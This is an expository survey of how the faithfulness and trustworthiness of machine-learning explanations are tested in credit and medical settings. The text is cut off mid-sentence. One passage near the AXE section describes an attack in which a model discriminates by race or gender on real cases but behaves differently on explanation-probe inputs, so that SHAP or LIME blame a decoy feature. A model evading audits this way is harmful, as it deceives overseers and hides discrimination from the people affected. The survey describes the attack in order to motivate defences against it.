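# Measuring and Auditing the Trustworthiness of Model Explanations in High-Risk Domains

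## What a model explanation is, and what it means to trust one

A model explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and hospitals use them to flag disease on scans. The people these decisions affect, and often those who make them, cannot follow the model itself. Either it is too complicated for anyone to understand or a company keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain these models, usually with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly.

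Developers hope that an explanation will show whether an output is sound, and that people will then trust the model as much as it deserves. These hopes need different tests, because an explanation's accuracy does not determine whether people find it convincing.

### One loan refusal and one scan

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant based on a model's score. The applicant earns £30,000 a year and missed a payment last spring. In a hospital, another model marks a chest X-ray as probable pneumonia. Either output could come with several different explanations.

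A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The applicant might read that the missed payment added 17 percentage points to the estimated risk of default and the low income added 13. On an X-ray the inputs are pixels, and a list of pixel scores would be useless to a radiologist, so software shows a heatmap over the image instead. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a common way to make a heatmap for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in successive layers. The method measures how sensitive the score for "pneumonia" is to activity in the last convolutional layer and turns the result into a coarse map of the regions that contributed to that score.

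A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not how it used them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Likewise, a map that highlighted the lower left lung on a chest X-ray would not show whether the model had detected fluid, a rib shadow or the edge of a pacemaker.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the model's output would have been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a loan applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the X-ray, a counterfactual would be an altered image of the same lung, without the cloudy area, that the model scores as healthy.

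An explanation can also be a written reason, such as "opacity in the left lower lobe, consistent with infection". Some systems produce these with a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that nothing guarantees such an explanation matches what the model did. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) similarly consider it unclear whether large language models' answers are faithful to the step-by-step reasoning printed with them.

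Finally, the model may be its own explanation. Rudin describes a model of three if-then rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age and the number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts that takes more than 130 factors. A bank could print a model of that size on the refusal letter. Rudin argues that simple models generally predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, as a credit file does. She concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs checking. Researchers had applied the label to attention, a component of language models that weights some words more than others, but later work cast doubt on those weights as explanations.

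### How SHAP divides up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a widely used attribution method. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

In an invented example, the model's average estimate of default risk is 10% and its estimate for our applicant is 40%, so the 30-point difference must be divided between income and the missed payment. The expected estimate is 16% given only the income and 20% given only the missed payment. If income comes first, it accounts for 6 points and the missed payment for the other 24. If the missed payment comes first, it accounts for 10 points and income for 20. The split depends on the order because the inputs interact,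 with a missed payment raising this model's estimate more when income is low. SHAP averages the two orders, giving income 13 points and the missed payment 17.

With more inputs the calculation is the same, over every possible order. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already known, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only that group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division has all of the following properties: the shares add up to exactly the gap between this output and the average, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much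 as before. The number of groups doubles with each added input, and twenty inputs already make over a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. A linear model with independent inputs needs no sampling. There the share is just the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average.

The proof leaves the analyst one choice, which is how to treat an input as unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the main options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Software can fill in a missing income using all applicants, or only those who resemble this applicant on the inputs already known. The results agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, and inputs such as income and savings rarely are. Two analysts can therefore both compute SHAP correctly and give the applicant different numbers. Explanations vary even more across attribution methods. Sarpong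 and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They also caution against reading attributions as causes. Clearing the missed payment would not necessarily lower the risk by the 17 points attributed to it.

### How a counterfactual search works

A counterfactual search begins with the output the applicant wanted. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and alter the applicant's data, looking for the values $x'$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

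$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's real data, $f$ the model, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. The left-hand term penalises outputs far from $y'$, and the right-hand term penalises changes to the applicant's data. The search starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the sum, then raises $\lambda$ to give the left-hand term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. Several random starts can yield several answers, which is useful because an applicant may be able to clear a debt but not raise a salary.

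The suggested changes depend heavily on the distance measure $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search returned an impossible grade average of 8.4. Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grades added little to the distance. When they instead divided each change by the variable's typical spread and summed the absolute values, the search left the grade average unchanged and returned an exam score of 34.9. This second measure tends to change few variables, which also shortens the letter.

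For both black students in the example, the search raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which showed that the model's output depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the output depends on. The search also does not account for how the variables affect one another in the world. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, it found the insulin level at which a woman's score would fall to about 0.5. A doctor could not treat that level as a prescription, because it describes only how the model behaves.

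### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a false account with no sign that it is false.

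An explanation may be unfaithful even if it reproduces the model's outputs. Rudin describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Because both variables correlate with race, an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well even though the model doesn't use race.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither people's judgments of an explanation nor its usefulness to them can show that it is faithful. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show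 how the model reached its answers.

Not every use of an explanation requires it to be faithful. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest that a service robot might do better to give an explanation its user will readily accept than a true one. For tracing faults or checking compliance, they want the explanation to reflect the real decision process. They also note that end users may be unable to tell which kind they are getting. Explanations of loan refusals and diagnoses need to be faithful, since people will contest or act on them.

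Researchers disagree about how faithful explanations must be before people can trust them. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reply, in effect, that any explanation simpler than the model loses information and must fail somewhere, so researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can tell which explanations are wrong. Knowing that 90% of explanations are right is little help to a refused applicant who has to judge the one they received. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring faithfulness for particular regions of the input, or even single cases, which would help if someone can make it work.

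### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model or an explanation, which is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines both trust and trustworthiness in relation to a "contract", a specific thing the model is supposed to do. A person trusts a model when they believe it will fulfil the contract and they stand to lose if it does not. For example, a loan officer who relies on a credit score stands to lose if the borrower defaults, and an applicant stands to lose if the score is worse than they deserve. The contract has to be explicit because a model may fulfil one contract and fail another, as when a model that reads medical scans is accurate overall but performs poorly on scans of children.

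On this account, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A user who trusts a model for its attractive interface may turn out to be right, because well-funded teams tend to build both good models and attractive interfaces. But that user's trust would not change if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues derive a test from this, which is to measure trust before and after making the model better or worse. Distrust can be warranted in the same way. An explanation that leads a radiologist to stop using a faulty model has succeeded, so an increase in trust is not enough to establish whether explanations helped.

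Reliance is what a person does with the model's advice, mainly whether they follow it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use the word only for dependence on things that nobody thinks have intentions, such as a stool.) A physician short of time may follow advice she does not trust, while another who says she trusts the model may still recheck every scan. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

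A reader can also believe an explanation and for that very reason distrust the model. The table concerns trust in the explanation alone.

| | Reader trusts the explanation | Reader distrusts the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The letter blames a missed payment, which did drive the score. The applicant accepts this. | The heatmap lights up a corner of the X-ray, where the model did find its signal. The radiologist assumes the heatmap is broken. |
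| **Unfaithful** | The letter blames low income, but the postcode drove the score. The applicant finds the reason sensible and spends a year raising her income. | The written reason cites a shadow the model did not use. The radiologist covers the shadow, sees the same output, and disregards the reason. |

The applicant who raised her income may well be refused again. The radiologist who dismissed the heatmap ignored the best available evidence that the model is faulty.

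### What makes a domain high-risk

In ordinary terms, a domain is high-risk when a wrong output can harm people's health, liberty or livelihood and they have little power to check or undo it. High stakes alone do not create a need for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of aircraft collision avoidance systems, which can be trusted without explanations because they have been studied for a long time and validated in use. They argue that explanations are needed when designers could not specify everything that matters. A clinical model may be designed to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness completely.

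The European Union's AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes these as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as credit scoring that denies people loans, software that sorts job applications, and the scoring of exams. Scan-reading software is covered through product safety law. According to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under listed EU laws such as the Medical Devices Regulation, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement of May 2026 confirmed that the high-risk rules cover AI medical devices.

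The regime is not yet in force for either of our cases. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Computed tests, which they call functionally grounded, involve no human participants. A researcher chooses a measurable stand-in for quality, such as how few variables a model uses, and calculates it. Human-grounded tests give lay people a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, say what would have to change for a different output, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation). Application-grounded tests have experts do the real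 task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and check whether the explanation helps them catch errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence of usefulness and cost the most.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy being measured. This is sensible for testing ease of understanding. But if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that readers can judge only plausibility, even a realistic experiment in a clinic cannot replace comparing an explanation with the model itself to test faithfulness. Forward simulation, which asks participants to predict the model's outputs, comes closer because those who predict correctly have learned something true about its behaviour. However, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues warn that good prediction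 does not establish that trust exists or that it is warranted. They also object to studies that ask about trust when nothing is at stake. Of seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, they found only two or three demanding and consequential enough for trust to be an issue.

For the refused applicant, a computed test can establish whether the missed payment drove the score, and a mathematical proof can establish whether any explanation method of that type could reliably have detected this. Questionnaires and interviews record whether applicants say they believe the letter. Experiments with lay people show whether they understand it and what they do next, while experiments with clinicians show whether a heatmap improves their diagnoses or only makes them more confident. An audit examines one system's explanations, such as the letters this bank sends about its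 model's decisions. Legal and ethical arguments address what reasons the bank owes the applicant.

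## Computed tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Computed tests compare an explanation with the model, without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Most alter something, usually the input, and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. The best-known tests apply to feature attributions and to short lists of important inputs, such as the reasons on a refusal letter. Reasons written by language models need separate tests.

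### Removing the inputs an explanation names

Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.90. Her file has three marks against her: a missed payment (A), high debt (B) and a short credit history (C). The refusal letter has room for two reasons. The lender reruns the model with some of the marks replaced by ordinary values. The predicted risk is 0.80 when only A and B remain, 0.60 when only A and C remain, 0.30 when only B remains and 0.40 when only C remains.

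Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give formulas for eight tests that could help the lender choose. Two of them come from ERASER, the benchmark for explanations of language models. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls without the named inputs, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only the named inputs:

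$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained, $R$ is the set of inputs named in the explanation, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the case without those inputs, and $x^{R}$ is the case with only those inputs. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

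| Reasons on the letter | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The letter that names A and C does better on comprehensiveness because removing those two lowers the score most. The letter that names A and B does better on sufficiency because those two come closest to producing the full score by themselves. Both results are correct, so a lender who reports only one can choose the test that favors the letter it prefers.

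A heatmap has no obvious cut-off between named and unnamed pixels, so researchers delete pixels gradually, starting with the most important, and watch the score fall. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big]$$

where $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked inputs and $L$ is the number of steps. A good ranking makes the score fall early, which gives a large area. The deletion score measures the area under the same kind of curve, so there a small number is good. Insertion works in the other direction, starting from a blurred image and restoring the most important pixels first, and a good ranking brings the score back quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, also deleted the least important pixels first, in which case a good map should make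 the score fall slowly.

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) uses random noise instead of deletion:

$$\text{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\big|s(x)-s(x')\big|$$

where $x'$ is the case after adding noise to its $k$ highest-ranked inputs. For a yes-or-no input, the software flips the value with some fixed probability. The companion measure, PGU, adds the noise to all the other inputs instead. High PGI and low PGU count as faithful. Both use the absolute change, so they cannot tell an input that raised the applicant's risk from one that lowered it.

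All these scores depend on the model as well as the explanation, so comparing them between models is risky. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) trained a classifier on European Court of Human Rights judgments, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. With the penalty, SHAP explanations had worse sufficiency in all five training runs, although neither accuracy nor measured fairness changed. A penalty on shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP may have become less faithful, or the model trained with the penalty may rely on more words, in which case any short list of words would score worse.

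### Predicting how the score will change

An attribution gives each input a number, so a test can check the numbers as well as the ranking. Infidelity is the average squared error of the changes they predict:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^{\top}I$ is the fall in score that the attributions $\phi$ predict, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall. Zero is a perfect result. Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. It removes random groups of inputs, all of the same size, and correlates each group's total attribution with the fall in score:

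$$\text{faithfulness correlation}=\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

If every attribution is twice as large as it should be, infidelity gets worse and the correlation stays the same.

In the loan example, suppose the model also scores 0.50 on B and C together. Removing A, B or C alone then lowers the score by 0.40, 0.30 or 0.10, respectively. Attributions of those sizes have zero infidelity if the test removes one input at a time. But adding them gives a predicted fall of 0.70 for removing A and B together, while the actual fall is 0.50. For A and C, the predicted fall is 0.50 and the actual fall is 0.60. Because the inputs interact, no three attributions could match all five falls by addition.

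A poor score may therefore come from the model's complexity rather than a bad explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tries to separate these two causes by turning the attributions into a predictor, testing it on new data, and also reporting how close the model is to additive. If the model is far from additive, no additive explanation could have done much better.

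Infidelity can also conflict with both ERASER tests. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four inputs and three attributions for the same output. One attribution scores best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness, because each test checks a different claim about the model. The model is well behaved, in that adding an input never lowers its score.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

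To remove income from a credit file, a removal test has to put another value in its place. The result may be a combination that no real applicant has, such as zero income and a large mortgage. On an X-ray, the test might cover part of the lung with a grey square. If the score then falls, the model may have relied on the covered part, or the square itself may have disrupted the prediction. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes this objection to perturbation tests generally, because they do not check whether the altered inputs resemble the training data. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), rankings of attribution methods on the deletion and insertion tests are also highly sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

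Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied a version of it to credit data in five steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training case and average them into one ranking of the inputs.
2. Replace the top 5% of inputs with their average values, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
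4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
5. Repeat with 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the inputs.

The new model was trained on inputs containing the filler, so the filler should not disrupt its predictions. Katakam summarises the results as the area under the accuracy curve, $\int_0^{0.5}\text{acc}(p)\,dp$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs removed. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster and the ranking was better.

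On records of 30,000 credit-card customers, the areas under the ROAR accuracy curves for five attribution methods ranged from 0.3743 to 0.3834. Dividing by the 0.5 range of fractions removed gives average accuracies of about 75% to 77%, compared with 77.4% for the original model. Removing up to half the inputs therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on average, whichever method ranked them. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important inputs. Credit records may also be so repetitive that a retrained model can do without almost any one input, in which case ROAR could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

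A more basic limitation for the refused applicant is that ROAR evaluates an explanation method overall and cannot evaluate a single explanation, as Tomsett and colleagues point out. It also tests newly trained models, not the one used to refuse her.

Retraining has a further problem. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the developers of a later test, ROAD, showed that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the answer; for example, a dog-shaped hole in a photograph still suggests a dog. ROAD keeps the original model and fills the gap with estimated values plus a little noise to make the hole harder to see. *Smaller is Better* (2025) used ROAD to remove the top-ranked inputs a few at a time and track the fall in accuracy. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* instead regenerates the input without the content under test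 and compares the result with deleting the same amount at random.

Developers can also train the model on the kinds of alterations the test will use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, along with the requirement that attributions predict the effects of certain alterations of that kind. This is a sound approach for a developer who plans the test before training, but an auditor examining a credit model already in use has to test the model as the provider trained it.

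### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that scrambles the model and leaves the input unchanged. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two versions. In the first, the researcher computes a heatmap for an image before and after replacing the model's trained weights with random ones. In the second, the researcher trains another model on the same images with shuffled labels and compares the two models' heatmaps. In both versions, the heatmap from the trained weights, $\phi_\theta(x)$, should have low similarity to the one from the scrambled model, $\phi_{\theta'}(x)$, as measured by a statistic such as rank correlation.

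Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. A radiologist using such a map could see a crisp outline of the lung that had nothing to do with how the model reached its diagnosis.

Researchers still use the check on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight in an image classifier and recomputed its maps for 100 photographs. The average correlation between the new and original maps was 0.278, and their selected regions overlapped in only 4% of their combined area. The maps therefore depend on what the model learned, but that does not make them faithful, because meaningless noise computed from the weights would also change completely.

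Researchers dispute whether failing the weight test is more informative than passing it, although it should be. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) cites several groups that found confounding factors in the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges such shortcomings and uses the test only to complement others.

### Planting the right answer

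Nobody knows the correct attributions for real data, so some researchers generate data from a rule they choose. Katakam created three datasets, each with 5,000 cases and 20 inputs. Only the first five or six inputs affected the label, and the rest were noise. The rule was linear in one dataset, nonlinear in another, and based on products of inputs in the third. After training a neural network on each dataset, Katakam compared the attributions with those implied by the rule.

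The table gives the rank correlation with the planted answer, followed by the share of attribution that went to noise inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one case. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline case to the real one. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method.

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Products of inputs |
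|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |

On the hardest task, half of SHAP's attribution went to inputs unrelated to the label. This does not necessarily mean that SHAP misdescribed the network, because the planted answer describes only the rule that produced the labels. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly, including labels that Katakam had corrupted with random noise. They may have done so by using the unrelated inputs, in which case attributing something to those inputs would be faithful. Katakam scored only cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Hedström and colleagues note that finding the true answer would require perfect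 knowledge of the model.

A planted answer can also mislead when the model uses an input that, by itself, carries no information about the outcome. Suppose the brightness of a lung on an X-ray reflects both disease and the scanner's exposure setting, while the brightness of a blank corner reflects only the exposure. A good model will use the corner to subtract the effect of exposure from the lung's brightness, even though the corner alone carries no information about disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) observes that even a linear model's weights will mark it as important.

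Some benchmarks count attribution to suppressors as an error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two of them, the image benchmark XAI-TRIS and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes an earlier image test in which attribution methods had to find simple shapes made of four squares. The methods did not find them consistently, and in some cases an edge detector with no access to the model did better.

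An explanation that highlights a suppressor is faithful to the model but misleads readers looking for signs of disease, so whether it is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a watermark that a model uses only to cancel out unwanted variation. Another model might use the watermark as a shortcut to the label, which would be a serious fault. Feature attributions alone cannot show which way a model is using it.

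### Stability under small changes

Two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 should normally receive the same reasons. A common way to test this is to search near a real case for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

A low value means that the explanation is stable within the distance $\varepsilon$. It does not guarantee faithfulness, because a bank that gave every applicant the same explanation would score perfectly. Tomsett and colleagues similarly note that a heatmap giving every pixel equal weight meets several proposed mathematical requirements but is useless. An unstable explanation may also be faithful. If the model treats incomes just above and below £30,000 very differently, the explanation should change there too.

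### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods conflicted. They were concerned when the methods gave different top inputs, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Differences in the numbers themselves did not concern them much, since the methods use different scales.

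Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations share:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

The two letters, one naming A and B and the other naming A and C, would score one half. Stricter measures also require each shared input to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of inputs, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

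They then applied six explanation methods to models trained on credit, reoffending, news and image data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that inputs one method ranked high the other tended to rank low. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit records, which have 20 inputs, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

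On images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts. In 86% of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Going with the majority of methods would not be much better, since several methods can share a fault.

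### How often the tests disagree

Faithfulness tests ought to settle these conflicts, but early studies found that the tests conflict as well. Tomsett and colleagues trained a small image classifier and scored four heatmap methods and an edge detector, using AOPC and a correlation test that perturbs one pixel at a time. They replaced deleted pixels either with the average colour or with random colours. To find out whether a test ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next, they borrowed a statistic from psychology, Krippendorff's alpha:

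$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. They concluded that the tests could be unreliable on individual images, that details such as the replacement colour affected the results, and that the tests were not measuring the same thing. A heatmap method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for the scan in front of the doctor.

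Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the US bank Capital One checked three tests against a known answer in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). They used a logistic regression, for which the correct attribution is each input's weight multiplied by its value. They shuffled a growing share of these correct explanations, so that more cases were matched with another case's explanation. A valid test should give steadily worse scores as this share grows. Scores from a deletion-curve test worsened steadily, but PGI scores did not. The third test, which measures how closely explanations from different methods resemble one another, barely responded until half of the explanations had been shuffled.

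On a dataset of spam emails, PGI ranked random numbers above one version of integrated gradients. Which version ranked first also depended on how many inputs the test perturbed, a number the theory does not determine. One version ranked first with up to 11 inputs, another with 12 to 41, and a third with more than 41.

Hedström and colleagues found that the same heatmap method ranked first of three methods on one faithfulness test and last on another. Because there was no true answer to compare against, they proposed checking how reliable the tests themselves are. A test's score should change little after small changes that don't affect the model's prediction, and it should change a lot after a disruptive change such as randomising the model. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed another criterion, the probability that a test gives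 the better score to the more faithful of two explanations.

Newer studies still find only partial agreement between faithfulness tests. *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness test and others, but no correlation between infidelity and any of them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* ranked four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. It compared the rankings from its new score with those from two other metrics and found average correlations of 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity.

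Calling an explanation "faithful" therefore means little without specifying the test, the filler and the number of inputs removed. Good scores on every test would still not show whether the explanation helps anyone.

### Telling apart models that predict alike

A bank can often train several models that are about equally accurate but use different inputs. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. An explanation method may describe some of these models more faithfully than others. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP's faithfulness score ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across a set of models trained on Californian house prices. Random attributions scored about zero.

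Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that a good evaluation should reveal such differences. It should also not depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, because a dishonest provider can exploit that behaviour. In an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019, a model decides by race or gender on realistic cases but behaves differently on the artificial cases that SHAP or LIME generates. The explanation then attributes the model's decisions to a harmless decoy feature.

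Their test, AXE, uses only real cases. For each applicant, the software takes the $n$ inputs that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ people in the dataset who are most similar on those inputs alone. It uses the model's decisions about those people to guess its decision about the applicant. The score is the proportion of correct guesses:

$$\text{AXE}=\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{\nu}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i=m(x_i)\big]$$

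where $\nu$ is the number of cases, $\hat{y}_i$ is the guess and $m(x_i)$ is the model's actual decision.

Rawal and colleagues set up ten versions of the attack using one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. They wrote the competing explanations by hand. Some named the race or gender input that the model used, and others named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher all ten times, while PGI failed to do so three times and PGU seven times. For one credit model that favoured men, PGI scored the true explanation at 0.032 and the decoy at 0.148, while AXE scored them at 1.000 and 0.680.

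This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, though the task was easy because a single input determined every decision. AXE also ignores the size and sign of each attribution, so it would not detect an error in an explanation that showed a missed payment as helping the applicant. And it measures how well an input predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses that input. If postcode were closely correlated with race, an explanation naming postcode would score nearly as well as one that correctly named race.

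AXE gives an explanation the same score for two models that make the same decision in every recorded case, even if one uses income and the other uses postcode. To tell the models apart without looking inside them, an auditor would have to try cases that are not in the records, such as a real applicant with her postcode changed, and some of those will be unlike anything the models saw in training.

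## What mathematics shows about the limits of explanations

A theorem can cover every model of some kind, while a computed test scores only particular explanations of particular models. A theorem can therefore show that a method cannot answer a particular question, however carefully a lender applies it. Most of the theorems below rest on the observation that many different models could have produced the one output and one explanation that a refused loan applicant sees.

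### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with the class of models the person considers possible, such as all decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. An applicant who learns her score can discard every model that would have scored her differently, which leaves the set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. If she also gets the explanation, she can discard the models that don't fit it, which leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$.

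An explanation is informative if this second step limits what the model could predict for other people:

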